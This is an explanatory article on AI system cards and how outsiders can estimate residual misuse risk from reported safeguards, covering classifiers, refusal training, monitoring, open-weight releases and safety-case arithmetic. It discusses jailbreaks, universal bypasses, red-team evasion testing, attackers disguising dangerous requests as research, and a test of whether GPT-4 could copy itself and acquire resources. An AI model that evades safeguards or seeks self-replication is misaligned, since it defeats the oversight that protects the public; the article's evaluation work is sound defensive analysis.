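# System cards and safeguards: what developers publish, and what outside readers can conclude about residual risk

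## What is a system card, and what counts as a safeguard?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards apply when people use it. Some developers call this document a model card, after the older, much shorter format it grew out of. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or using a filter to block some of its answers. People outside the company can rarely examine these measures, so they often depend on the card to judge how much risk remains.

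### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the model card in response to bias, such as that of commercial face recognition software that made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers had no way to learn of these errors beforehand, and they came to light only when the people affected spoke up. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. Its nine sections run from the model's version and intended use, through test data and results, to ethical considerations and caveats. Developers would report results by group and by combinations of groups, so a smile detector's card might show its error rate for older women as well as its overall rate. This helps buyers decide whether a model will work for the people and conditions they have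 in mind.

Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covered some 32,000 of them. It also reported an experiment comparing weekly downloads of models whose cards the researchers had worked on with those of a control group.

However, a model is seldom the whole product. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that does different jobs in a system that flags harmful posts and in one that recommends posts to users. A card for the classifier alone describes neither system. Meta therefore published a pilot "system card" for the whole process that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind the idea, proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use people's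 data.

Meta wanted its system cards to help ordinary users understand why they saw what they saw. OpenAI used the name differently, for image generators such as DALL·E 2 and, in March 2023, for the language model GPT-4. The GPT-4 card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), covers dangers ranging from false statements to cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, many of them for red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards to find the weak points. The card describes two versions of the model: GPT-4-early, which had learned to follow instructions but had minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released. It also covers measures outside the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It excludes custom fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and image input, so its account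 of the system leaves out some ways of using the model.

### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A system card accompanies a particular release, while a safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards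 sufficiently reduce the risk. To judge whether a given model's safeguards meet that commitment, a reader needs evidence about that model.

Some developers also publish risk reports, usually on a schedule, that assess the risk from their models as a whole. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says on its Transparency Hub (updated in July 2026) that its system cards cover capabilities, limitations, safety tests and red-teaming. Its risk reports appear every three to six months and add threat models (accounts of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where the model would help), the safeguards in force and an overall judgement of the level of risk. Anthropic also has two frameworks, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and another for its legal duties under California's SB 53 and other rules.

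A reader who opens only the system card may therefore miss the developer's own conclusion about risk. Other companies divide the material differently, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's safety framework, states that the company stores the relevant data from its risk evaluations in its model cards.

### One harmful request, stage by stage

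A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. If someone asks such a model for working code to attack a hospital's record system, several safeguards are meant to prevent it from giving a usable answer.

The restrictions on a model can depend on the user's type of account. A hospital's security staff may have good reason to send the same request as an attacker, so some developers give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions, an arrangement called trusted access. Anthropic restricts cyber work ranging from ransomware, which has little legitimate use, to the search for vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for access to select models. Anthropic also let launch partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software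 use one model, Mythos Preview, for defensive work. Our imagined attacker has an ordinary account and so gets the restricted service.

Next, an input classifier may check the request. A classifier is a separate automated system that labels text or images as harmful or harmless, and it can block a request before the model produces anything. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists such classifiers and ChatGPT's own refusals as separate layers of the same product.

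If the request gets through, the next safeguard is refusal training, which is built into the model itself. For GPT-4, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and those predictions become the reward in further training. OpenAI added a more targeted signal by giving a copy of GPT-4 a written rubric and having it sort answers into types, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe reply. Training then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones, since early versions had refused too much. The company reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but conceded that "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the training, still worked.

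An output classifier checks what the model has written, so it can catch a working attack in the answer to a request that looked innocent, such as a debugging exercise. Developers can also adapt filters outside the model to the context, whereas refusal training affects every product built on the model. OpenAI gives the example of "I will kill you", which may be acceptable in a story but is undesirable in a chatbot for children.

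Monitoring and enforcement work over a longer period. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, automated systems and human reviewers look for violations of OpenAI's policies, and users who repeatedly send violating prompts may get a warning, a suspension or a ban. These measures do little to prevent the first harmful answer, but they limit how many attempts one account can make and give the developer examples of attacks it can use to improve the other safeguards.

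All of these stages depend on the attacker having to use the developer's service. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model, can run a copy elsewhere and skip most of these stages. Securing the weights is therefore also a safeguard, and METR found it in eleven of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic reports two-party controls on its models, access checks for each user, and multifactor authentication.

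*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts processes as well as technical measures as safeguards, provided that their purpose is to prevent harm. A ban procedure therefore qualifies, but a usage policy qualifies only weakly, because an unenforced prohibition stops few people who mean harm. Red-teaming and capability tests are not safeguards in the sense used here, because they measure a risk, and the risk falls only if the developer acts on the result.

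### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk that a model would pose with no safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with the safeguards working as they do in practice, including their failures and gaps. OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4 roughly illustrate the difference. The company often described GPT-4's dangers by reference to GPT-4-early because that version had so few safeguards, although OpenAI had already filtered some erotic text out of the training data.

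NVIDIA's framework puts numbers on the same distinction. Simkin and colleagues score each hazard by multiplying three factors:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Each factor runs from 1 to 4, so their product lies between 1 and 64. Observability scores are higher for hazards that are hard to detect or predict. In a sample entry on disinformation, three controls reduce the score from 49 to a residual 5. Blocking toxic prompts lowers the likelihood, limiting the rate of requests slows the onset of harm, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect. These figures are illustrative, since no combination of values on the published scales multiplies to 49. The sample entry also has no column for evidence that the controls work, although the credibility of the reduction depends on that evidence.

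A capability score cannot supply that evidence. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF, the training that did most to instil its refusals. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed more, some rising and others falling, but a reader who saw only the averages could not tell which model would refuse to help with an attack. The score would also be 74.0% whether OpenAI ran the trained model behind classifiers and account monitoring or posted its weights on a public website, although the residual risk may be very different.

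The same reasoning applies to tests of dangerous skills, which exams of this sort do not measure. A very low score on a well-run test of writing attack code, for example, is reassuring because safeguards have little to prevent when the model cannot do the task. Once a model can do it, a higher score indicates more inherent risk but does not show how strong the safeguards are.

### What disappears when the weights are public

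Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the safeguards around the hospital request run on the developer's servers, so they are not included in the download.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Before training | Its effect persists, but further training can add the missing material |
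| Refusal training | In the weights | Travels with each copy; further training can weaken or remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer's servers | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy installs new ones |
| Monitoring and bans | Developer's accounts | Gone |
| Trusted access | Developer's accounts | Gone, since everyone has the same model |
| Security of the weights | Developer's infrastructure | Nothing left to protect |

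Whether refusal training survives modification matters most here, because it is the main protection against misuse that remains in the downloaded model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, proposes a checklist of disclosures for developers. The list includes statements that safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified versions, that a small amount of extra training can degrade a model's alignment, and that no technical mechanism exists to enforce limits on use. These are proposed disclosures, not test results. OpenAI had earlier made a related point about GPT-4, that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour while its underlying capabilities, including the potential to generate harmful content, remain latent.

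Companies that build on an open-weight model can restore some safeguards. For example, they can use NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, to add jailbreak detection and content filters. An honest business may well do so, but an attacker who runs a private copy has no reason to, so for deliberate misuse the residual risk of an open-weight model is close to its inherent risk. That risk can still be low, since a model that counts stock on supermarket shelves is of little use to an attacker even if anyone can download it. Simkin and colleagues accept that a downloadable model offers fewer opportunities for mitigation, but they add that its residual risk is not always greater than that of a complete system.

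### Who reads a system card

Mitchell and colleagues already expected a mixed readership, including software developers, policymakers and the people affected by a model's decisions. Readers of today's cards differ in what they want to learn from them.

Customers want to know whether the model suits their product and which protections they must add themselves. Some filters in the developer's own chatbot may not apply to a firm that uses the model through a programming interface. Other developers compare results with their own and look for methods worth copying; OpenAI ended the GPT-4 card by urging them to adopt several layers of mitigation. Journalists look for admissions. For example, a press article on DALL·E 2, reposted by the AI Incident Database, quoted OpenAI's statement in its own risk document that even a harmless preview could spur others to invest in similar technology.

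Governments need to know whether the safeguards that a company has promised exist and, where the law now requires disclosure, whether the company has complied. Brundage and colleagues also name investors and insurers, who bear part of the cost when a safeguard fails, as parties who need to verify such promises. Researchers need the most detail about each test: which version of the model the developer used, which safeguards were switched on, and how hard the testers tried to break them. For example, the GPT-4 card reports that the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective. But the group had no access to the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged had improvements relevant to the task.

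## How does a reader get from a safeguard to the risk that remains?

A safeguard reduces risk by changing what happens when someone tries to cause harm, so a reader can estimate the remaining risk by following such attempts from beginning to end. Some number of people seriously try. Some of them get past the safeguards before the developer stops them. For some of those, the model's help makes the difference between failure and success, and each success does a certain amount of harm. For a single threat model, the product of these factors is the expected harm per year:

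Expected harm = serious attempts × chance of getting through × chance that the help is decisive × harm per success

Risk researchers use similar formulas. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone sets off a chain of events by the probability that the whole chain occurs and by the harm at the end of it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for each route to harm, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and adds up the differences. The formula above splits the single probability in these papers into two, to separate the strength of the safeguards from the usefulness of the model. The word "decisive" replaces the subtraction because it excludes attackers who would have succeeded with a search engine, who add nothing to the model's risk.

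A system card helps much more with some of these factors than with others.

| Factor | Main sources of evidence | What a system card can add |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | Police and intelligence work, developers' records of misuse | Little |
| Chance of getting through | Red-teaming, classifier tests, coverage of products and users | Most of what an outsider can learn |
| Chance that the help is decisive | Capability tests, trials of people working with and without the model | A part, since practical barriers lie outside the model |
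| Harm per success | Past incidents, specialists in the field | Very little |

The best public evidence about attempted misuse often comes from documents other than system cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. Such a report gives only a minimum for the number of attempts, since it cannot include operations that nobody noticed.

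Whether a model's help is decisive depends on more than the quality of its answers. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that information alone may not get someone past practical barriers such as access to a laboratory and dangerous materials. A model could therefore do very well on a biology test and still seldom turn an attempt that would have failed into a successful one.

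Estimates of harm can also differ widely. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide per year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The global figure is about 30 times larger, partly because it includes unreported crime and spending on defence.

### A worked example, and what a gap in coverage does to it

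The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to use a model for a certain kind of attack, each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the help is decisive for 5% of those who do:

100 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 successful attacks a year

That is one success every two years on average. If a success does $20 million of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

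Now suppose that 5 of the 100 use a route that the safeguard does not cover, such as an older product or a partner's platform. These 5 all get through, while the other 95 face the same safeguard as before:

(95 × 0.10 × 0.05) + (5 × 1 × 0.05) = 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725

The risk has risen by 45%, although the safeguard is as strong as before. Even thorough red-teaming of the main product would not reveal the increase. The number of attackers using the easier route may also grow beyond 5, because others can switch to it once they hear of it. If 50 attackers used it, there would be 2.75 successes a year.

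According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one such gap at Anthropic lasted eleven months. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends that developers state whether safeguards are adequate for each major way of deploying a model, rather than making a single statement for the whole model.

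The rise would still be 45% with 1,000 attempts, or with any other figure for decisive help or harm, as long as 5% of attempts took the uncovered route. An outsider can therefore work out how much a gap matters relative to the rest of the risk without knowing how many attackers exist. Whether 0.725 successes a year is tolerable depends instead on how serious the harm is, which differs between a fraudulent email and an epidemic.

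### Why "95% recall" can mean low or high risk

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a classifier catches. If a card reports 95% recall, the classifier missed 5 of every 100 harmful cases in the developer's test. This 5% miss rate measures something different from the chance of getting through in the formula, so one can't simply be substituted for the other.

If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting past a classifier, an attacker who needs just one answer and can try 20 times without losing the account has a 64% chance of success (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attacker who needs three separate answers and loses access for good the first time the classifier catches a request has a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05³). The classifier is the same in both cases, but the chance of success differs by a factor of more than 5,000 because it also depends on the task and on what the developer does after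 a detection.

Attackers also learn, so they may use approaches that a fixed set of test cases doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about one of its recent models, warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A classifier could catch 95% of the blunt requests in a test set but far fewer requests from people who take care to seem legitimate.

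The most serious failure is a bypass that works nearly every time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a "universal jailbreak" as an automatic or trivially easy way to turn any question into one that the model answers as if it had no restrictions. The average over a test set is irrelevant for someone who has one. If 20 of the 100 attackers in the worked example had such a bypass, 28 would get through instead of 10, and successes would rise from 0.5 to 1.4 a year, with no change in recall on the original test set.

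A reader therefore needs to know whether reliable bypasses are in circulation and how quickly the developer closes them. One of Anthropic's risk reports has a section on this. Resilience to new kinds of attack is hard to measure in advance, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not rank combinations of safeguards by effectiveness, because measuring that resilience is still an active research area.

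Readers also can't work out how many harmful cases get past layered safeguards if a system card gives only the recall of each layer. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 20% of harmful cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of cases get past both. If the same disguise fools both, as many as 20% may get past, in which case the second classifier adds nothing. A test of the layers together is therefore more useful than separate recall figures.

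### Ten harmful conversations in ten million

Recall also does not measure how often a classifier flags harmless conversations, which vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 10 conversations in 10 million are harmful, and that a classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It will catch 9 or 10 of the harmful conversations but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

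How much the classifier reduces the remaining risk depends on what the developer does when it flags a conversation. Automatic blocking would stop nearly all the harmful conversations but also interrupt about 10,000 harmless ones. If staff first read each flagged conversation for five minutes, they need more than 800 hours, and an attacker may well have finished before anyone reads their conversation. In that case, the 95% figure overstates how much harm the classifier prevents.

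A false-positive rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes an experimental detector that wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average. The rate was zero on coding and mathematics problems but about 3% to 6% on a set of general instructions, depending on the underlying language model. At 1.5%, the 10 million conversations would produce 150,000 flags. Intimate or emotional conversations seem even harder to judge. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language-model configurations as judges of chats between people and AI companions and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%. Neither source measured a developer's working classifier for weapons or cyberattacks, so their figures mainly show how much the rate depends on the classifier and on the harmless material in the test.

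Developers can reduce the number of false flags with a second classifier. If it also had 95% recall, checked only the flagged conversations, and wrongly kept 1% of the harmless ones, about 100 false flags and 9 correct ones would remain, which reviewers could manage. But this calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If the first wrongly flags a vaccine researcher's questions, the second is likely to flag them too.

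A developer can always raise a classifier's recall by making it flag more readily, but this also produces more false positives. In the extreme case, a classifier that flags everything has 100% recall. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same setting, preferably measured on traffic that resembles real use.

### What zero failures in a test can show

Suppose a card reports that testers made 300 attempts against a safeguard and none succeeded. The true success rate may still be above zero, since the testers could have been unlucky. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

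(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 attempts without a success, the bound is 1%, and for 3,000 it is 0.1%. To bound the rate at one in a million, testers would need 3 million attempts without a success. A single success in n attempts raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

If the chance of getting through is at most 1%, the worked example gives at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 successes a year, a tenth of the original figure. But a limit estimated from a test applies to real attempts only if the test attempts were independent and resembled the real ones.

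The assumption that the attempts are independent is easily violated. If the 300 attempts were small variations on one idea, they may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. The testers may also have had much less time than a real attacker, or less skill. If the developer changed the model or its classifiers after the test, the bound does not describe the system people are using. And if the human or automated grader missed a success, the count of zero is wrong.

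Test success rates can also mislead because an attempt in a test is often a single message, while an attempt in the risk formula is a project that may last for weeks. If each message has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can send 100 independent messages has a 63% chance of at least one success. Running more similar trials tightens the bound on the success rate of the attacks testers tried, but gives no information about attacks they didn't think of.

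### The UK AI Security Institute's five principles

To produce better evidence, a developer has to decide what it is trying to show before it starts testing. In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, proposed a five-step process in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The Institute also wants developers to name the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they make. This determines which attempts count in the risk formula.
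2. The developer describes the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep both effective over time. The principles leave out protection against theft of the model.
3. The developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough, for example from red-teaming, existing sets of test prompts or automated attacks. Third parties should either produce some of this evidence or review it. Tests may cover individual components or all of them combined.
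4. The developer plans regular reassessment, because new bypasses can weaken a safeguard that was strong on the day of release.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. The Institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

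The order matters because a red-team result can only support or undermine a claim that someone has stated. If testers find no universal bypass in two weeks, that may be strong evidence that a safeguard would stop amateurs but weak evidence that it would stop a well-funded group. But the principles don't include a formula for converting this evidence into an amount of risk, and a developer could follow all five steps and still set the requirement too low.

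### From the effort of evasion to an estimate of risk

The Institute and several collaborators tried to supply that missing link with the example by Clymer and colleagues, published in May 2025. It is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Some safety cases argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability case and notes that a model with dangerous capabilities needs a case built on mitigations instead. Clymer and colleagues work through a mitigation-based case for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request.

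The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguard. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps an attacker would need help with. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers, which the developer grades from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as good as the unrestricted model's. Each tester's results form a curve relating the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

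Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. The main testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their scores for each ban. To work out how much time to add, a second team tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

The next step converts time into risk. In the paper's model, the expected annual harm is

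a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

Safeguards enter the calculation by delaying the attacker. If a novice makes Q requests a day to the unrestricted assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice also needs the evasion time E(r) that the red team measured, so the same chance of success now takes longer to reach:

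p(with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days) = p(unrestricted, after r/Q days)

As an invented example, suppose a novice with the unrestricted assistant needs 60 days and 600 requests to reach a 20% chance of success, and that getting 600 answers past the safeguards takes another 90 days, for a total of 150. Suppose also that 40 of 100 attackers would persist for 60 days but only 5 would persist for 150, and that those who give up earlier have no chance. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 8 to 1. If the same 100 attackers would have had 0.4 expected successes with no AI at all, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.6.

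This method accounts for adaptive attackers better than recall does, because the testers also adapt and the time they spend doing so is counted. Its credibility therefore depends on the testers. Clymer and colleagues want them to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, to have at least the same resources and information about the safeguards, and to be paid a bonus for each success. They should own no shares in the developer, since shareholders would gain from a release. The testers can also take the requests in any order, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's and raises the estimate of risk.

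The developer keeps testing after release and commits to bringing the risk back down within a month if it is heading for the agreed threshold, either by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal bypass suddenly appeared. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and they accept that it would be much too slow for a harm that takes only a few days. They leave such fast threats unsolved, and they also expect the approach to struggle where a handful of answers is enough to do serious damage.

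### Objections to putting a number on the risk

Most of the inputs to such a calculation are judgements. In the example safety case, threat specialists estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chances of success without AI. Capability tests inform the estimate of their chances with an unrestricted assistant. Only the time needed to evade the safeguards comes from testing the safeguards themselves. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and say some of its assumptions are false. A developer can, however, choose cautious values.

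Other attempts to quantify risk face the same shortage of evidence. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their cyber model as illustrative. They find the evidence weakest on how much difference release conditions make, the part of the model that accounts for safeguards. For biology, they judge the evidence too thin to support any number.

Murray and colleagues reply that a number can at least be corrected. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no such rise, someone has to revise it. A warning that risk will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. Numbers can also be compared with a limit, as in aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

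This is a good reply for cybercrime, where attacks are frequent enough to count, although Murray and colleagues concede that models and attacks change at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to a given level of AI capability. The reply is weaker for a rare catastrophe, because nobody can check within a useful period whether the risk of an engineered epidemic was one in 100 years or one in 1,000 years.

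Another objection is that the longer an argument is, the harder it is to be confident in its conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with just seven components. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A complete case has many more components, several of which are predictions about how people will behave. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can often reach such confidence, but they still recommend the exercise because looking for the weakest component improves the case. They add that less confidence in each argument is needed when several independent arguments support the same claim, because one can fail without undermining the others.

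Multiplying average values can also hide the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total where a few extreme events account for much of the harm, and they would model those events separately. They also leave out the link between how easy an attack is and how many people try it. In the worked example, if the chance of getting through doubled to 20% and twice as many attackers tried as a result, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.5 to 2, but a reader who changed one factor at a time would see it rise only to 1.

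Some kinds of help do not fit the product well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper on cyberattacks, notes that some stages of an attack, such as gathering information about the target, arguably cannot fail. AI may still improve the results of those stages and so make later ones more likely to succeed. The paper also considers attacks on targets that nobody would have attempted without AI. For these, the baseline number of attempts is zero and past incidents are no guide.

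Cautious assumptions are the usual remedy for this uncertainty, but Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations which exaggerate the danger would "cry wolf" and burden developers for no benefit. GovAI sketches a compromise in which evaluators combine their findings into graded "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker. Developers would then not have to publish an annual figure for expected harm. Someone would still have to decide which level is enough for which model, which depends on how many such attackers there are and how much damage they could do.

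## What should a system card say about safeguards?

Readers can check a developer's conclusion about residual risk only if they see the evidence behind it, whether the conclusion is a number or a graded level. The table lists nine items that would give them most of that evidence. It pairs each item with the question it answers and with invented examples of weak and strong reporting, all about safeguards against cyberattacks.

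| Item | Question | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and blocking line | Whom should the safeguards stop, and from doing what? | "We prohibit malicious cyber activity." | "The safeguards should stop criminals without specialist training. We block working attack code and allow explanations of published flaws." |
| Safeguards in place | What protects the model, and at which stage? | "We use multiple layers of protection." | "We use refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier. Either classifier can block an answer." |
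| Coverage and exemptions | Where do the safeguards not apply? | "Safeguards apply across our products." | "The output classifier covers 97% of traffic. It does not run on our batch service or for 60 vetted security firms." |
| Recall and false-positive rate | How much does the classifier catch, and how much harmless use does it flag? | "Our classifier is over 90% effective." | "It caught 475 of 500 attack requests from outside specialists and flagged 0.3% of 20,000 harmless coding conversations, at the setting now in use." |
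| Red-teaming | How hard did capable people try to get through? | "Experts tested the model extensively." | "Eight paid testers spent 600 hours on the release version. They found two bypasses, and we have fixed one." |
| Detection and response | How long can an attacker carry on? | "We monitor for misuse and act swiftly." | "Staff reviewed half of flagged accounts within two hours and 95% within a day." |
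| Trusted access | Who gets fewer restrictions, and what replaces them? | "Selected partners may receive expanded access." | "The 60 vetted firms use the model without the output classifier. We verify each firm and log all its use." |
| Changes since the last card | Is the protection stronger or weaker than before? | "We have improved our safeguards." | "We made the classifier less sensitive. This halved false positives and cut recall from 97% to 95%." |
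| Decision rule and verdict | Why did the developer release the model, and what would change its mind? | "We consider the risk acceptable." | "Our rule was to release only if 500 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. We judge the risk low and would restrict access if one appeared." |

### What the safeguards should stop, and where they apply

The threat model determines how much testing is enough. Clymer and colleagues, for example, define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count only efforts of more than two weeks as attempts. Readers need a definition this specific, rather than a mention of "malicious actors", to judge whether the red team had enough time and skill to stand in for the attacker.

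The card should also describe the line between blocked and allowed content, preferably with an example close to each side, because recall depends on where that line is. A developer that allows all searches for software vulnerabilities, because defenders need them, won't count an attacker's search as a miss. Its classifier could catch 95% of what the developer calls harmful and still let through requests that an outside specialist would block.

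A list of safeguards is more useful if it includes what each one does when it detects something. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the input classifier rejects a harmful request at once and logs it, but a user is banned only after repeated suspicious requests. The card should also name common safeguards that the developer does not use, because readers can't otherwise tell whether an omitted safeguard is unused or just undocumented. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) graded the documentation of open-weight models on a scale from no mention of a safeguard to a dedicated section, and cautioned that "no mention" does not mean the developer failed to implement the safeguard.

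A system card should state what share of traffic a safeguard covers, which kinds of product, customer and access route it leaves out, and why. The share alone is not enough because attackers can switch to an uncovered route.

### Test results that a reader can interpret

A recall figure needs a margin of error. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government AI institutes, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its score on similar tasks runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. The same interval applies to the recall of a classifier that catches 83 of 100 harmful requests.

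Developers often can't publish the harmful requests in a test set, since these might teach people how to make weapons or attack computers. They can still report how they created and checked the set, which languages it includes, and perhaps a few synthetic examples. They should describe the set of harmless requests in the same way, since the false-positive rate depends on which requests are in it. If they used a language model to decide which answers were harmful, they should also report how many of its decisions people checked.

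To interpret red-team results, a reader needs to know how many testers there were, what skills and access they had, how long they worked, and how the developer rewarded success. The card should also report what they found, what the developer fixed, and whether the testers tried again after the fix. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, warns that organisations may be unable to reproduce an attacker's resources, time or niche expertise. A developer can at least state where its testers fell short of the attacker in its threat model.

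*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, adds two useful questions. Did the results come from a different version of the model than the one released? And did the developer run any evaluations it did not report? A developer that ran five red-team exercises and published only the one that found nothing could give readers a badly wrong impression without stating anything false.

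### What happens once people use the model

"Response time" can refer to three delays: from a harmful request to its detection, from detection to action against the account, and from the discovery of a bypass to a fix that protects everyone. A card should report them separately. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer, for instance, updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to counter new jailbreaks, but readers can't infer from this how soon it bans the person who used one. Slow cases matter as well as typical ones. If staff review half of flagged accounts within two hours but take a week over the slowest 5%, an attacker with several accounts has a fair chance of finishing the task on one of them before staff review it.

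Real incidents are a check on these figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes indicators for whether developers disclose major security incidents and misuse incidents, and clearly define a process for outsiders to report flaws.

If a developer offers trusted access, the system card should state how many users are vetted, what types of users they are, what checks they pass, which restrictions the developer lifts for them and which protections remain. Few vetted users are likely to be attackers, but anyone who steals one of their accounts gets a less restricted model, so the card should also describe how those accounts are secured.

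Changes in test results since the last card are only meaningful if the developer tests the old and new safeguards on the same material. If recall rises from 90% to 95% on a new test set, the new set may simply be easier. Developers should also report when they have deliberately loosened a safeguard, even if they did so to reduce false positives.

### The decision and what would overturn it

A developer should set its decision rule before it sees the test results, so that it can't adjust the rule to fit them. The system card should then state the rule, the developer's conclusion about residual risk, and the findings that would reverse that conclusion.

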